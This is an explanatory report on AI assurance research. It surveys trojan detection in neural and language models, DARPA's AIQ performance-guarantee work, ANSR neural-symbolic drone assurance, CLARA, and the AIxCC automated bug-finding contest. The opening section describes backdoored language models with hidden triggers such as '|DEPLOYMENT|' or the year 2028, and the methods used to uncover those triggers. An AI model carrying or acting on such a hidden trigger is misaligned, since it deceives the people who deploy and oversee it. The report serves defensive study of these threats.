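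Other researchers look for clues to the trigger's meaning. For a model whose trigger was "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars, the method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" highest. None of them set off the trojan, but they would help an investigator narrow the search. *From Poisoned to Aware* uses reinforcement learning to get a poisoned model to state its own trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues studied triggers such as the year being 2028, assuming that the investigator already knows the harmful action. Their methods worked on toy trojans but failed in more realistic settings.

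### Cost, data and model size

| Method | What it needs besides the model | Main cost | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Classifier trained on weights | Many similar models, known to be clean or trojaned | Obtaining those models | A probability |
| Last-layer test | Nothing | Very little | A suspected target class |
| Trigger inversion | A few clean inputs | A new search for every model | A candidate trigger |
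| BAIT | About 20 clean prompts | Trying every token as a first word | The attacker's response |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner | Ordinary questions and a test for the behavior | Generating and scoring text | A candidate trigger |

Once trained, a weight classifier usually runs quickly. ICSI's took about ten minutes for a set of PDF malware models. It took 34 hours for a set of object detectors, for which it computed many singular values. Inversion is much slower unless someone adapts it to the task. Reese and colleagues report that existing methods needed an average of 50 hours for a single object detector, when TrojAI allowed ten minutes. Purdue's ODSCAN reduced this to a few hundred seconds by first trying to change all the model's boxes and then focusing on those that responded most.

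Larger models are a problem for both approaches. ICSI's accuracy fell as models grew, probably because spare capacity helps to hide a trojan. But larger models also produce more statistics for the classifier to learn from, and different architectures aren't strictly comparable, so size may not be the only cause. Reese and colleagues consider inversion arguably the program's most successful approach, especially as models grew. For the language models, which were the largest, the teams succeeded by searching for a fixed response or a memorized phrase rather than an unknown trigger.

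The Indiana team proposed using weight analysis to screen many models quickly, then inversion to confirm the suspicious ones. This would save much computing and provide better evidence than a probability. However, if an attacker disguised a model's weights well enough to pass the screening, the model would never be checked by inversion.

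## Can AIQ turn test scores into guarantees about what a model will do?

The few public results from DARPA's AIQ program include theorems about simplified models and ways to compare models using their answers, but no guarantee of how a large language model will perform in everyday use. Such a guarantee is difficult because a test score is evidence only about questions like the ones on the test.

### What a test score proves

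Suppose a model answers 950 of 1,000 test questions correctly. Its score is 95%, but it may have been lucky with the questions. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, limits how much luck could have helped:

probability that the score is too high by t or more ≤ e^(−2nt²)

Here n is the number of questions, and the score is too high if it exceeds the model's true rate, which is the share of all the questions the test could have included that the model would get right. For n = 1,000, the right-hand side is 5% when t is 0.039, so a tester can be 95% confident that the true rate is above about 91%. The same score on 10,000 questions would raise this limit to about 94%.

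The inequality works for any model, however complicated, but the tester has to draw the questions independently and at random. If the 1,000 questions are 100 questions in ten wordings each, the model may tend to get all ten wordings of a question right or all ten wrong. The tester can then count on only 100 independent results, and the limit drops to about 83%.

The 91% guarantee also requires that users' questions come from the same source as the test questions. If 20% of users' questions are of a kind the test left out, the model might get all of them wrong, so the guarantee falls to 0.8 × 91%, or about 73%. Adding more test questions from the old source, however many, could raise it only to 76%. AIQ aims to close this gap between tested and untested questions.

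How testers score the answers also affects how predictable a model seems. In the call for proposals, DARPA cites a 2023 paper by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo as evidence that poor scoring can make abilities seem to appear suddenly as models grow. For example, if a model adding numbers gets each digit of a ten-digit answer right half the time, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right about once in 1,000 attempts. At 90% per digit, it gets the whole answer right 35% of the time. The ability seems to appear suddenly if testers count only perfect answers, but counting correct digits shows a gradual improvement that is much easier to predict.

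### Single problems, classes of problems and architectures

DARPA divided the work into three levels, which it calls specific problems, classes of problems and natural classes of problems.

For specific problems, a team might see a model's results on 900 arithmetic word problems and have to predict its score on another 100. DARPA suggests repeating this with different questions held back each time. The prediction should be within 5% of the measured value, but a test of 100 questions is too small to check that fairly. If the model's true rate is 80%, chance typically moves its score by about 4 percentage points, so a theory that correctly put the rate at 80% would miss the target about a third of the time.

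One of the mathematical tools DARPA suggests for this level is *Lipschitz continuity*, which limits how quickly a function can change:

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ K × d(x, y)

Suppose a model's chances of answering two questions correctly differ by at most K times the distance between the questions, where K is a fixed number. If K is 2 and the model has a 90% chance on a tested question, it has at least a 70% chance on a rewording at a distance of 0.1. At a distance of 0.5, the lower limit is below zero and therefore useless.

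To use this, someone has to define the distance between two questions. "Is this drug safe for children?" and "Is this drug safe for chickens?" differ by only a few letters but need different answers. GARD's researchers could at least measure how much an attacker had changed each pixel. Someone also has to find K, and for a large network the smallest value that anyone can prove may be too large to be useful.

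A class of problems is a set of related questions, such as logic puzzles in French. DARPA hopes to predict results for such classes partly from the skills they combine. Suppose a model translates French puzzles correctly 90% of the time and solves English ones 90% of the time. If each skill works as well in combination as it does alone, the model will both translate and solve a French puzzle correctly 80% to 90% of the time, depending on how often the two errors coincide. A theory would have to justify that assumption, because a slightly clumsy translation could ruin a puzzle.

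Claims about classes are also harder to test. *Measurement to Meaning* (2025) distinguishes accuracy on textbook algebra questions, which testers can measure directly, from "mathematical reasoning", which they can only infer. A claim needs stronger evidence the further it goes beyond what was measured. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI*, a policymakers' guide to the same work, gives the example of a model solving problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. People may conclude that the model reasons like an expert mathematician, but reasoning like one also requires common sense and adaptability, which the problems don't test.

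For natural classes, researchers start from a class of problems and try to find the model design that suits it best. DARPA's example is whether Llama or Phi-2, language models from Meta and Microsoft, would do better at logical reasoning. Some of the mathematics DARPA mentions could answer such questions before anyone trains the model. This is already possible in a very simple case. A network that only adds up the numbers representing each word gives the same output for "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog", however much training it gets.

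DARPA assigned specific problems and classes to the first 18-month phase, and combinations of classes and model designs to the second. DARPA planned to start in January 2025, but SRI International got its contract on May 15, 2025, according to SAM Daily's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ)* (2025), a copy of the government's award notice. If the first phase began then, it runs until about November 2026, and its final evaluation may not have happened yet.

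### How a theorem becomes a test

DARPA wanted mathematicians, statisticians or theoretical computer scientists to lead the theory teams, and specialists in AI evaluation to do the testing. The theory teams first check their predictions on their own data, then give the testers their software and a list of the assumptions behind the predictions. The testers, with help from a government team, test the predictions on larger datasets and models.

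DARPA specified that the tests would use Llama and at least one of five other open models, such as Phi-2 or the image generator Stable Diffusion. It said the testers would "close" the open models by fine-tuning them. DARPA didn't explain this, but fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so a theory team could no longer look up the exact weights in the public version.

This fits the goal of understanding what models can do "without access to internals", which appears in *Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ)*, a summary of the program by the contract-tracking company HigherGov, but not in the call itself. The summary adds that studying the internals of open models should help, because proprietary models have similar designs. The goal makes sense for a government that rents its AI, because a customer of a proprietary chatbot usually sees only its answers, while TrojAI's hypothetical buyer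 has the model's weights.

The software company Kitware leads the testing. Another notice from SAM Daily puts its contract at $3,715,656. Kitware is developing the Mathematical Assurance and Generative AI Network Evaluation Toolkit (MAGNET). Unlike ordinary benchmarks, which measure a model's abilities, MAGNET tests theories about models. Each test starts with an *evaluation card*, which sets out a claim, its conditions and details of the AI system. Kitware's *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* (2025) calls the card a "contract" between developers and evaluators. MAGNET then runs an experiment that can support or disprove the claim.

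Hoeffding's inequality can serve as an example, though it isn't one of Kitware's. The claim on its card would be that if a tester draws 1,000 questions at random, there is at most a 5% chance that the model's true rate is more than 0.039 below its score. To check this, testers could take 100,000 questions that a model has already answered, so that they know its true rate for the whole collection. They would draw 1,000 of these at random, subtract 0.039 from the model's score to get the lower limit, and repeat this thousands of times. The true rate would almost never be below the limit, because the inequality sets the limit lower than necessary.

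The testers could then draw the 1,000 questions from history and apply the limit to questions about chemistry. If the limit often failed, that wouldn't refute a correct proof of the inequality, but it would show that nobody should use the inequality to predict chemistry scores from history scores. When a prediction fails, either an assumption is false in that setting or someone has made a mistake in the proof, the software or the test, so in practice MAGNET is largely a way to test assumptions.

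Kitware also plans to generate difficult questions from outside the original subject area, including some designed to make models fail. A theory could easily pass if the testers used only questions like those its developers had studied.

The paper *MAGNET*, which Kitware presented at a workshop in December 2025, describes an early prototype. In August 2026 Kitware called MAGNET an open-source system for evaluating guarantees, but didn't report how any team's theory had performed.

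### What the theory teams have published

Kitware says AIQ has many teams, but DARPA's program page, *AIQ*, doesn't name them. Harvard University is one recipient of AIQ money, according to the acknowledgements in a paper by one of its researchers. SRI has a contract worth about $1.8 million, but the contract notice doesn't specify whether SRI is working on theory or testing.

The Harvard paper, *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025), addresses the problem of new questions. In-context learning means that a model learns a task from examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. In the paper's simplified version, each task has a linear rule, such as "multiply the first number by 2 and the second by 3, then add them". The model has to work out the rule from examples and apply it to new numbers.

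During training, the model learns what rules usually look like as well as how to read examples. Suppose the multipliers in the training rules were usually close to zero, with a variance of 0.1, and the examples in a prompt allow the model to estimate a multiplier with an error variance of 0.1. The best strategy is then to halve the estimate, because a large value is as likely to come from error as from the rule:

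0.1 / (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.5

If a user gives the model a task with a multiplier of 2, the model will behave as if the multiplier were about 1. This habit helped in training but causes an error when the tasks change.

The Harvard researchers derived an exact formula for the average error when the test rules follow a different pattern from the training rules. From it they obtained a measure of how well the training and test tasks match. They found that more varied training tasks can improve or worsen the results, depending on this match. The theorem assumes random inputs, linear rules, very large numbers of inputs and examples, and a simplified transformer (the type of network behind most language models) without the usual nonlinear parts. In experiments, the measure also predicted the performance of transformers with those parts, which suggests the result doesn't depend entirely on the simplification.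 But linear rules are still far simpler than the tasks people give a chatbot.

Other researchers study models only through their answers. *Black-box model classification under the discriminative factorization* (2026), which acknowledges an AIQ award, is about sorting such models into categories. It cites earlier work on the *data kernel perspective space*, a kind of map that places models with similar answers close together. Carey Priebe, a statistician at Johns Hopkins University, helped develop this method. DARPA also cites a personal communication from him for its suggestion of Lipschitz continuity.

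To make the map, a tester asks every model the same questions, repeating each one because the answers vary. Software turns each answer into a list of numbers, with similar lists for similar answers. The tester averages the lists for each question, measures how far apart each pair of models is, and uses those distances to place the models on the map. If a model hasn't taken some benchmark but the models around it scored about 70%, then 70% is a reasonable guess for its score.

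Random variation in the answers makes each model's position uncertain. *Concentration bounds on response-based vector embeddings of black-box generative models* (2025) proves, under certain technical conditions, how many answers a tester needs to place the models to a chosen accuracy with high probability. Halving the random error in an average generally takes four times as many answers. *Data Kernel Perspective Space Performance Guarantees for Synthetic Data from Transformer Models* (2026) applies the same method to model-written text used to train other models.

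Even a perfectly accurate map depends on the questions the tester chose. If a model has a well-hidden trojan and none of the questions contains the trigger, the model will appear in almost the same place on the map as a clean copy. The theorem bounds the random error in the answers to those questions but gives no assurance about answers to other questions.

### The program manager's review of the first year

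AIQ's program manager, Patrick Shafto, reviewed the program's first year in a talk, *Combining theory and benchmarks*, at a workshop in Seoul on July 10, 2026. He wrote in the abstract that there is "essentially no way to guarantee or even predict performance in deployment". He said he would point out promising ways forward, but the abstract contains no results.

Kitware's *Advancing the Science of Foundation Model Performance at ICML 2026* (2026) adds that the talk covered Kitware's work and the use of AI to translate theories into Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. It doesn't report how close any team's predictions came to the 5% target. The workshop accepted more than 100 papers, and several of its organizers work on AIQ, but the papers didn't necessarily come from the program.

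Lean can catch mistakes in proofs, which is useful when many teams are producing new theorems and few people can check them. It can't check whether a theorem's assumptions are true of a real model. The AI might also mistranslate the theorem, and Lean would then confirm a correct proof of the wrong statement, so someone still has to compare the Lean version with what the researchers meant.

### When the assumptions fail

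Critics could object that any assumption strong enough to support a theorem will be false in use. Hoeffding's inequality gives a useful number because it assumes that new questions come from the same source as the test questions. Without some assumption about the new questions, no theorem could rule out a model getting all of them wrong. The Harvard formula allows the tasks to change, but only from one set of linear rules to another, and someone has to know how they changed.

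AIQ writes the assumptions down and tests them on full-size models. This is better than leaving them unstated, but MAGNET's experiments also use questions that someone selected. Even if a theory passes on 50 datasets, a user with a different kind of question still has to judge whether their case resembles those datasets.

Some assumptions are easier to check than a model's answers. A hospital may be unable to verify every diagnosis a model suggests, but it can count the patients from groups that were missing from the test. If their share rises to 20%, the hospital knows that the guarantee has fallen from 91% to 73% and can send those patients to a doctor. A weaker theorem is therefore more useful here than a stronger one if only the weaker theorem's conditions can be checked.

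This won't work as well against an attacker, who can look for questions that seem ordinary but make the model fail. AIQ's theorems are also mostly about averages, whereas proposals for provably safe AI call for proofs that a system can't cause certain kinds of harm. A model with a guaranteed accuracy of 91% could make an average of up to 90 mistakes per 1,000 answers, and the guarantee doesn't limit how serious they are.

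## Can ANSR's mix of neural networks and symbolic reasoning be assured?

Engineers can prove that the symbolic half of a neural-symbolic system follows its rules, but the system can still go wrong if the learned half gives the symbolic half bad information. One team in DARPA's ANSR program built a simulated drone that found about twice as many target cars as a simpler system, though without any formal guarantee.

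DARPA (2022) launched ANSR to combine two kinds of software with opposite weaknesses. A neural network can recognize a car through rain or branches, but nobody can tell from its weights when it will fail. A rule such as "never fly within 10 meters of a building" is easy to check, but it is useless until something identifies the building and its position from the camera's pixels. People also can't write enough rules to cover every situation. DARPA's call for proposals, *Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR)* (2022), gives the example of Cyc, a knowledge base with tens of millions of rules that is still inadequate for many real tasks.

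### Proving things about a network

DARPA had already tried to assure systems with learned parts in Assured Autonomy, a program it announced in August 2017 (DARPA, 2017). One method for this is *neural network verification*, proving that a network's output stays within certain limits for every input in a stated range.

Suppose a single neuron outputs 2a − b when that is positive and 0 otherwise. If a is between 0.4 and 0.6 and b is between 0.1 and 0.3, the smallest possible output is 2 × 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.5, and the largest is 2 × 0.6 − 0.1 = 1.1. This calculation covers every input in those ranges, while a tester could try a million inputs and still miss an exception.

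In deeper networks, such bounds become too loose. Suppose a second neuron outputs the positive part of 2a + b, which is between 0.9 and 1.5, and the next layer subtracts the first neuron's output from the second's. The true result is (2a + b) − (2a − b) = 2b, which is between 0.2 and 0.6. But a verifier that tracks only the two neurons' ranges must allow for anything from 0.9 − 1.1 = −0.2 to 1.5 − 0.5 = 1.0. No input can produce these extremes, because a would have to be high for one neuron and low for the other. If the safe limit is 0.7, the network is safe but the verifier can't prove it. The overestimate can grow with each layer until the range is too wide to be useful.

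A verifier can avoid this by considering the positive and negative cases of each neuron's sum separately. Fifty neurons whose sign is uncertain could produce 2⁵⁰ cases, more than a quadrillion. Better tools rule out many cases early, and researchers compare these tools in a regular competition. *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023), the report on that year's contest, acknowledges support from both Assured Autonomy and ANSR.

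Even a perfect verifier needs an exactly stated property, and nobody can write one for "recognize every obstacle on the runway".

### An aircraft that stops when it can't see

Assured Autonomy's researchers therefore also worked on the system around the network. DARPA's *Assured Autonomy* calls the goal "continual assurance", which means engineers make a provisional case for safety during design, then keep checking and updating it while the system is in use.

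The University of California, Berkeley, Collins Aerospace and SGT tried this with Boeing on a taxiing aircraft. Berkeley's toolkit, VerifAI, uses formal models and specifications to analyze how a system with learned parts behaves in an uncertain environment. A separate safety mechanism monitored for abnormal inputs as the aircraft moved and selected a response.

The teams used a simulator and a small test aircraft, which had to follow the centerline and avoid obstacles. In the live exercise, the safety mechanism detected an obstacle and steered the aircraft around it. When the camera picture was noisy or obscured, the mechanism stopped the aircraft until it was safe to continue. Stopping is much easier on the ground than in the air. DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) reports the exercise as a success but gives no rates of missed problems or false alarms.

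HRL Laboratories calculated which circumstances could make a learned system fail, then reproduced them in simulation to confirm that they were dangerous. It also tested its tools on a military ground vehicle whose learned component sorted laser scanner points into "ground" and "non-ground" so that the vehicle could avoid obstacles. Sandeep Neema, the program manager, cautioned that all these technologies needed important further work before real use.

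By 2022, DARPA saw two remaining problems. Tools could find a network's defects, but engineers could only retrain the network and hope the defects went away. The safety mechanisms protected a vehicle but disrupted its mission if they were triggered too often. For example, a drone with a 1% chance of a false alarm each minute has only a 55% chance of completing an hour's flight without one.

### What DARPA asked for

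Neema was also ANSR's first program manager. Under the program's definition, a trustworthy surveillance drone might have to cope with both snow and a paint pattern meant to fool its camera, predictably stay out of a certain area, and have evidence of its safety. That evidence could combine a proof about the route planner with test results for the camera, which is less demanding than a proof about the whole system.

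DARPA sketched one way to train a hybrid. A neural network first fits the data, then a search algorithm looks for an equation or short program that can reproduce the data. The two results are combined, and the steps repeat until the symbolic part stops changing. With videos of falling objects, the symbolic part might settle on the law of gravity, which would also work for heights that weren't in the videos. DARPA offered this only as an illustration and expected teams to try many designs.

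It divided the work into four technical areas and DARPA announced the teams in September 2023:

| Technical area | Work | Teams |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Algorithms and architectures | Build the hybrid systems | UCLA, University of Central Florida, SRI International, Monash, Carnegie Mellon, Vanderbilt, UC Berkeley, Collins Aerospace |
| Specification and assurance | Gather proofs and other evidence, and estimate the remaining risk | SRI International, Vanderbilt, UC Berkeley, Collins Aerospace |
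| Platforms and demonstration | Provide the simulator, drone and test problems | Systems & Technology Research |
| Evaluation | Attack the systems and check the assurance claims | Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory |

ANSR's four assurance teams have to map an "assured region", the conditions under which they can show that a system meets its specification, and estimate the risk outside it. All four also build hybrid systems, so the Johns Hopkins laboratory provides the independent check.

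In the test mission, a soldier chooses an area of a busy city, and the drone has to explore it alone, tell friends from enemies and bystanders, and keep an accurate picture of what is going on. The drone also carries an "effects payload", a military term that can cover weapons, although a person supervises the payload's use.

The first phase lasts 18 months and tests the parts separately. In one test, the drone has to maneuver safely while the simulator supplies perfect perception. In another, it has to understand the scene while a person guides the flight. The second phase lasts 15 months and joins the parts. The third, also 15 months, ends with the live exercise.

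DARPA wanted ANSR systems to achieve a tenfold improvement over existing systems and to lose less than 5% in performance when evaluators change the scene, for instance by altering how people and vehicles move. It expected existing methods to recognize objects with 60% accuracy. Accuracy can't rise tenfold from 60%, but the error rate could fall tenfold, from 40% to 4%.

### A drone that looks for cars

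Systems & Technology Research and Microsoft built the program's simulator, HAMERITT. Keno, Pioch and colleagues (2024) report in *Simulation-based Scenario Generation for Robust Hybrid AI for Autonomy* that it generated more than 9,000 variations of search missions for the first evaluation, with changes in snow, fog, wind and camera noise. The simulator gives the drone a camera feed and symbolic information, such as "the garage is to the right of the car". When a team tests only its maneuvering, the simulator reports a target's exact location as soon as the target enters the camera's view. Testing maneuvering alone makes failures easier to trace, but it can't reveal problems that arise when the parts work together, such as turns that leave the camera with a poor view.

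*NEUSIS* (Cai, Rojas Cardenas and colleagues, 2024) tested a complete system on missions from this simulator. The drone has five minutes to find particular cars, such as a red SUV, in a suburb measuring 500 by 500 meters, which isn't enough time to search everywhere. It receives the search areas, the probability that each car is in each area, and the zones it must not enter.

Perception relies mainly on neural networks. A language model writes a short program that calls vision tools to find the cars, outline them, classify their color and type, and track them from frame to frame. The program then uses a depth camera and the drone's location to calculate where each car is.

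These results go into a symbolic *world model*, a map that records what the drone believes and how confident it is. The world model throws out detections that make no physical sense, such as a car inside a wall. It also combines repeated sightings by a method called Bayesian filtering, which gives more weight to the more reliable ones. Suppose earlier sightings put a car 10 meters along a street with a typical error of 2 meters, and a new one puts it at 14 meters with a typical error of 1 meter. A plain average would be 12. If the filter weights each position by one over its squared error, the result is

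(10 / 4 + 14 / 1) / (1 / 4 + 1) = 13.2

The planner contains no neural network. It decides which areas to visit and for how long by solving an optimization problem that weighs the chance of finding cars against travel time. A*, a standard route-finding algorithm, then finds a path around buildings and forbidden zones. Within each area, the drone keeps flying to the nearest point it hasn't visited.

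The baseline combined YOLO-World, a neural network that finds objects that match a description, with Fields2Cover, a route planner originally written for farm vehicles. A car counted as found if the drone reported it within 5 meters of its true position.

| Planner | Perception | World model | Share of cars found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | Baseline | No | 29.58% |
| NEUSIS | Baseline | No | 31.67% |
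| Baseline | NEUSIS | No | 36.17% |
| Baseline | NEUSIS | Yes | 36.32% |
| NEUSIS | NEUSIS | No | 40.27% |
| NEUSIS | NEUSIS | Yes | 61.82% |

The world model made almost no difference with the baseline planner but added more than 21 percentage points with the NEUSIS planner. This may be because the NEUSIS planner's routes show each car from more directions, which gives the world model better evidence to combine.

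These figures don't penalize false reports, and the baseline made many. The F1 score, which accounts for both missed cars and false reports, rose from 4.4 to 52.07 out of 100 for the reports at the end of each mission. That is about a twelvefold improvement, but the share of cars found only doubled, so whether NEUSIS would meet a tenfold target depends on the measure. About 40% of NEUSIS's final reports were still wrong.

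The comparison also doesn't isolate the benefit of symbolic reasoning, since the baseline's planner was symbolic too. Some of the gain came from ordinary engineering. In one version of the system, calculating a car's position from its whole visible surface, rather than from the center of a box drawn around it, raised the F1 score from 5.39 to 25.28. The evidence that the planner helped is better. When the simulator supplied perfect perception within 25 meters, a drone that visited areas in random order found 20.83% of the cars. Choosing areas by the likelihood of finding a car raised this to 43.75%, and the full optimization raised it to 53.45%.

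Cai and colleagues tested the drone only in simulation, where it began every mission with an exact map of the walls, trees and roads. A real drone might not have such a map. They acknowledge that the drone depends on accurate position and depth data.

### A controller written as a program

Another approach is to make the controller itself a short program that engineers can verify. In its call, DARPA cites a 2020 study by Greg Anderson and colleagues in which a system learned such programs from data. According to DARPA, the programs performed very well in a familiar environment and avoided crashes in an unfamiliar one.

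A simple invented example shows what a proof could look like. A drone flies toward a wall at no more than 10 meters per second and can slow down by 5 meters per second every second, so it needs at most 10² / (2 × 5) = 10 meters to stop. Ten times a second, its controller applies this rule:

if the wall is less than 11 meters away, brake; otherwise, do what the neural network recommends

The drone can fly at most 1 meter between checks, so if the wall is at least 11 meters away at one check, the drone still has at least 10 meters in which to stop at the next. It can't hit the wall whatever the network recommends, so nobody has to verify the network.

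The proof assumes the measured distance is correct. If a second neural network estimates the distance from camera images, its estimate might be 14 meters when the wall is only 8 meters away. The drone would then fly on and crash, even though the proof contains no mistake.

### When the inputs are learned

The main objection to ANSR's approach is that if symbolic rules depend on learned perception, they may only move the uncertainty to a different part of the system. Suppose a neural network detects 99% of obstacles and a planner avoids every detected obstacle. If the detection errors are independent, the network has only about a 60% chance of detecting every obstacle on a flight past 50 of them.

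One reply is that the proof spares engineers from testing everything the drone might do. If they can show that the distance estimate is never wrong by more than 2 meters, they can make the drone brake at 13 meters instead of 11, and the proof holds again. They can check the distance with another sensor, such as a laser. This reply is good for distances and speeds, but much less convincing for ANSR's harder task of telling fighters from bystanders, because no instrument measures whether someone is a fighter.

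Symbolic knowledge can also catch some of a neural network's mistakes in perception. DARPA cites an earlier system that used it to correct a network's estimates of the positions and orientations of objects, with accuracy 30% to 40% above the baseline in several cases. In one comparison by Cai and colleagues, adding the world model raised the share of correct final reports from about 45% to 58%. But such checks catch only implausible mistakes, so they would miss an orange car in a normal parking space being reported as red. An attacker who knew about the checks would try to cause errors of this kind.

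### The present state of ANSR, and CLARA

ANSR's budget gives a rough idea of its progress. Forecast International's *Intelligent Partnership in War* (2025) cites Pentagon figures of $9.6 million for fiscal 2023, $14 million for 2024, $19 million for 2025 and $4 million for 2026. The analyst attributes the 2026 drop to a budget reorganization and, probably, to the program nearing completion. But the program's 48 months, if counted from the announcement of the teams, would run until September 2027, so the live exercise may still be ahead. SRI's TrinityNS, a project from one of the larger teams, combines large pretrained models with logic programming. SRI's *Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (DARPA)* puts SRI's funding at $5.4 million.

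In February 2026, DARPA opened a related program called Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA). A different part of the agency, the Defense Sciences Office, runs it, and DARPA doesn't present it as ANSR's successor. The planned start was June 22, 2026, according to DARPA (2026). The program is to last two years, with at most $2 million for each team.

DARPA's *CLARA* criticizes the AI industry's practice of tacking reasoning software onto language models as a weak form of assurance. CLARA's teams are supposed to build logic into the learning itself. By that standard, NEUSIS would probably count as a loose combination, because its perception and planning are separate modules that exchange results.

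*Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA)* (Grosof, 2026) cites DeepProbLog, which trains neural networks and logical rules together, as an example of closer integration. In a standard exercise, such a system is trained on pairs of handwritten digit images labeled only with their sum. Suppose the network gives the first digit similar probabilities of being a 3 or an 8, but gives the second a high probability of being a 5. If the sum is 8, the addition rule implies that the first digit is a 3, and training adjusts the network accordingly.

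However, correct logic doesn't ensure that the network's symbols mean what they should. If every 3 in the training pictures came with a 5, the network could learn to read both digits as 4 and still get every total right. It would then answer 8 when shown two 3s. The problem of connecting symbols to the right things in the world is called grounding. When a prospective bidder asked who would solve it, DARPA answered in its *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2026) that the teams developing the hybrid methods could address it.

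Reasoning with probabilities can also take far too much computing. A system needs about 2⁶⁰⁰ probabilities, more than it could ever store, to describe every combination of 600 true-or-false statements. If the statements fall into 60 independent groups of ten, it needs only 60 × 2¹⁰ = 61,440. Another bidder objected that in practice nobody may know the groups in advance, and that learning them could be just as hard. DARPA agreed that learning them was a challenge but disagreed that it would necessarily require so much computing.

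CLARA's targets include automatic proofs of the system's answers, with an error rate no higher than that of existing systems. Grosof illustrates the value of such proofs with his 2015 pilot project on banking regulations. Its rules ran about 1,000 times faster than the mostly manual process, produced about a hundredth of the false alarms, and could provide an explanation for each conclusion. But a bank's records already describe its transactions in words and numbers, while a drone has to interpret images from its camera.

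A bidder argued that probabilistic reasoning can give guarantees only if the learned parts output accurate probabilities. For example, a rule might forbid an attack when the chance of a school bus nearby is above 1%. If the network outputs 0.5%, the rule allows the attack. But if a bus is present in 5% of such cases, the software has followed its rule and still allowed attacks that the rule should have prevented.

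DARPA replied that CLARA's systems should also report how reliable their probabilities are, for example by giving upper and lower bounds. If the network reported a range from 0.1% to 6%, a cautious rule would forbid the attack. Bounds would be an improvement, but someone has to establish that the true rate lies within them. If they use test data, they face the same difficulty as AIQ's researchers, because the bounds may not hold in situations unlike the tests.

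## What did the AI Cyber Challenge show?

In the 2025 final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), seven autonomous systems found 54 of the 63 flaws the organizers had planted in real open-source software, and repaired 43 of them. Unlike the other programs, AIxCC used AI to secure software, and teams earned no points for protecting the language models inside their own systems.

### The task

In DARPA's earlier Cyber Grand Challenge (2014–2016), systems attacked and defended programs written for the contest. AIxCC used real projects, such as curl, which transfers data over the internet, and Wireshark, which analyzes network traffic. The organizers wrote most of the flaws by hand, modeling them on past flaws, so that they could not be in any language model's training data. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the final, drawing on the finalists' code and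 the organizers' records. Taesoo Kim, who led the winning team, directed the study, but members of two other finalist teams and the organizing company also took part.

The scored part of the final had 48 challenges from 24 projects, the largest with 4.9 million lines of code. In 16 challenges, a system had 12 hours to search a whole project. In the other 32, it had six hours to check a recent change to the code. The round lasted about 143 hours, and the teams couldn't touch their systems during it. Each team could spend up to $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on language models. According to *ATLANTIS* (2025), Team Atlanta's paper on the winning system, the systems could use the internet only to reach approved language models and to download the files needed to build them.

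To prove that a flaw existed, a system had to supply an input that made the program fail, usually by crashing, in a way the organizers could reproduce. Each project came with small programs called harnesses, which feed an input to one part of the software. A patch had to stop the failure without breaking any of the program's normal functions.

The August 2024 semifinal had stricter rules. *Direction for Detection* (2024) reports that systems also had to identify the change in a project's history that introduced the flaw. They could submit a patch only if they had proved that the flaw existed. The organizers dropped the patch restriction for the final, so a system that was better at fixing flaws than finding them could still score.

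### The scoring

| Submission | Points |
| --- | --- |
| Proof that a flaw exists | 1 to 2 |
| Patch | 3 to 6 |
| Verdict on another tool's warning about a flaw | 0.5 to 1 |
| Bundle linking the findings about one flaw | −7 to 7 |

The points for proofs, patches and verdicts fell over time, reaching half their initial value at the deadline. Even a last-minute patch earned more than an immediate proof, because DARPA mainly wanted repairs. A single wrong link in a bundle turned the bundle's whole reward into a penalty.

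The organizers also reduced a team's score on each challenge if many of its submissions were wrong. If r is the share that were correct, the reductions that Zhang and colleagues list fit this formula:

multiplier = 1 − (1 − r)⁴

Wrong guesses noticeably reduced a team's score only when they were frequent. A system that was right 90% of the time lost 0.01% of its points, while one that was right half the time lost 6% and one that was right 40% of the time lost 13%.

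The organizers tested each patch against the proofs from all the teams. They also checked the patches by hand after the contest, according to *PatchIsland* (2026), a paper on Team Atlanta's patching system.

The top three teams won $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million. All seven finalists had released their systems as open source by September 2025, as the prize rules required, according to DARPA's podcast *AIxCC* (2025).

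### Combining fuzzing with language models

The finalists all used *fuzzing*, automated testing that runs a program on huge numbers of slightly altered inputs and keeps those that reach new parts of the code. Fuzzing is inexpensive, but it gets stuck when an input has to meet a precise condition. For example, a flaw might affect only files that contain a certain text in compressed form. Almost any random change to compressed data makes it unreadable, so the fuzzer almost never reaches the flaw. A language model can read the code, work out what the file must contain and write a short program that produces it.

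Six of the seven systems used language models to create starting inputs for their fuzzers. Five had the models look for likely flaws in the code and write inputs to trigger them. If such an input failed, the system could pass it to the fuzzer, which might change it enough to cause a crash.

To estimate how much this added, Zhang and colleagues ran ordinary fuzzers on the planted flaws. The finalists had found 22 flaws that these fuzzers missed, 15 of them in challenges about a recent change to the code. The language models were probably the main reason, since one finalist, FuzzingBrain, found several of the 22 using only language models and basic fuzzing. But the ordinary fuzzers might have found more with extra time or different starting inputs.

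To repair a flaw, a system asked a language model to write a patch, rebuilt the program and reran the proof to see whether it still caused a failure. All but one system also ran the project's own tests. If a patch failed, the model tried again with information about what had gone wrong. Some systems added checks, such as asking a language model to judge the patch or fuzzing the repaired program for a few minutes.

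### Three designs

According to Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals* (2025), the finalists disagreed about whether AI should replace or supplement traditional tools, and about how much risk to take when submitting results.

Team Atlanta, from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two South Korean universities, combined as many methods as it could in one system. Several independent modules searched for flaws and shared promising inputs. Eight patching agents with different designs worked on repairs, and the system stopped when one produced a patch that passed its checks.

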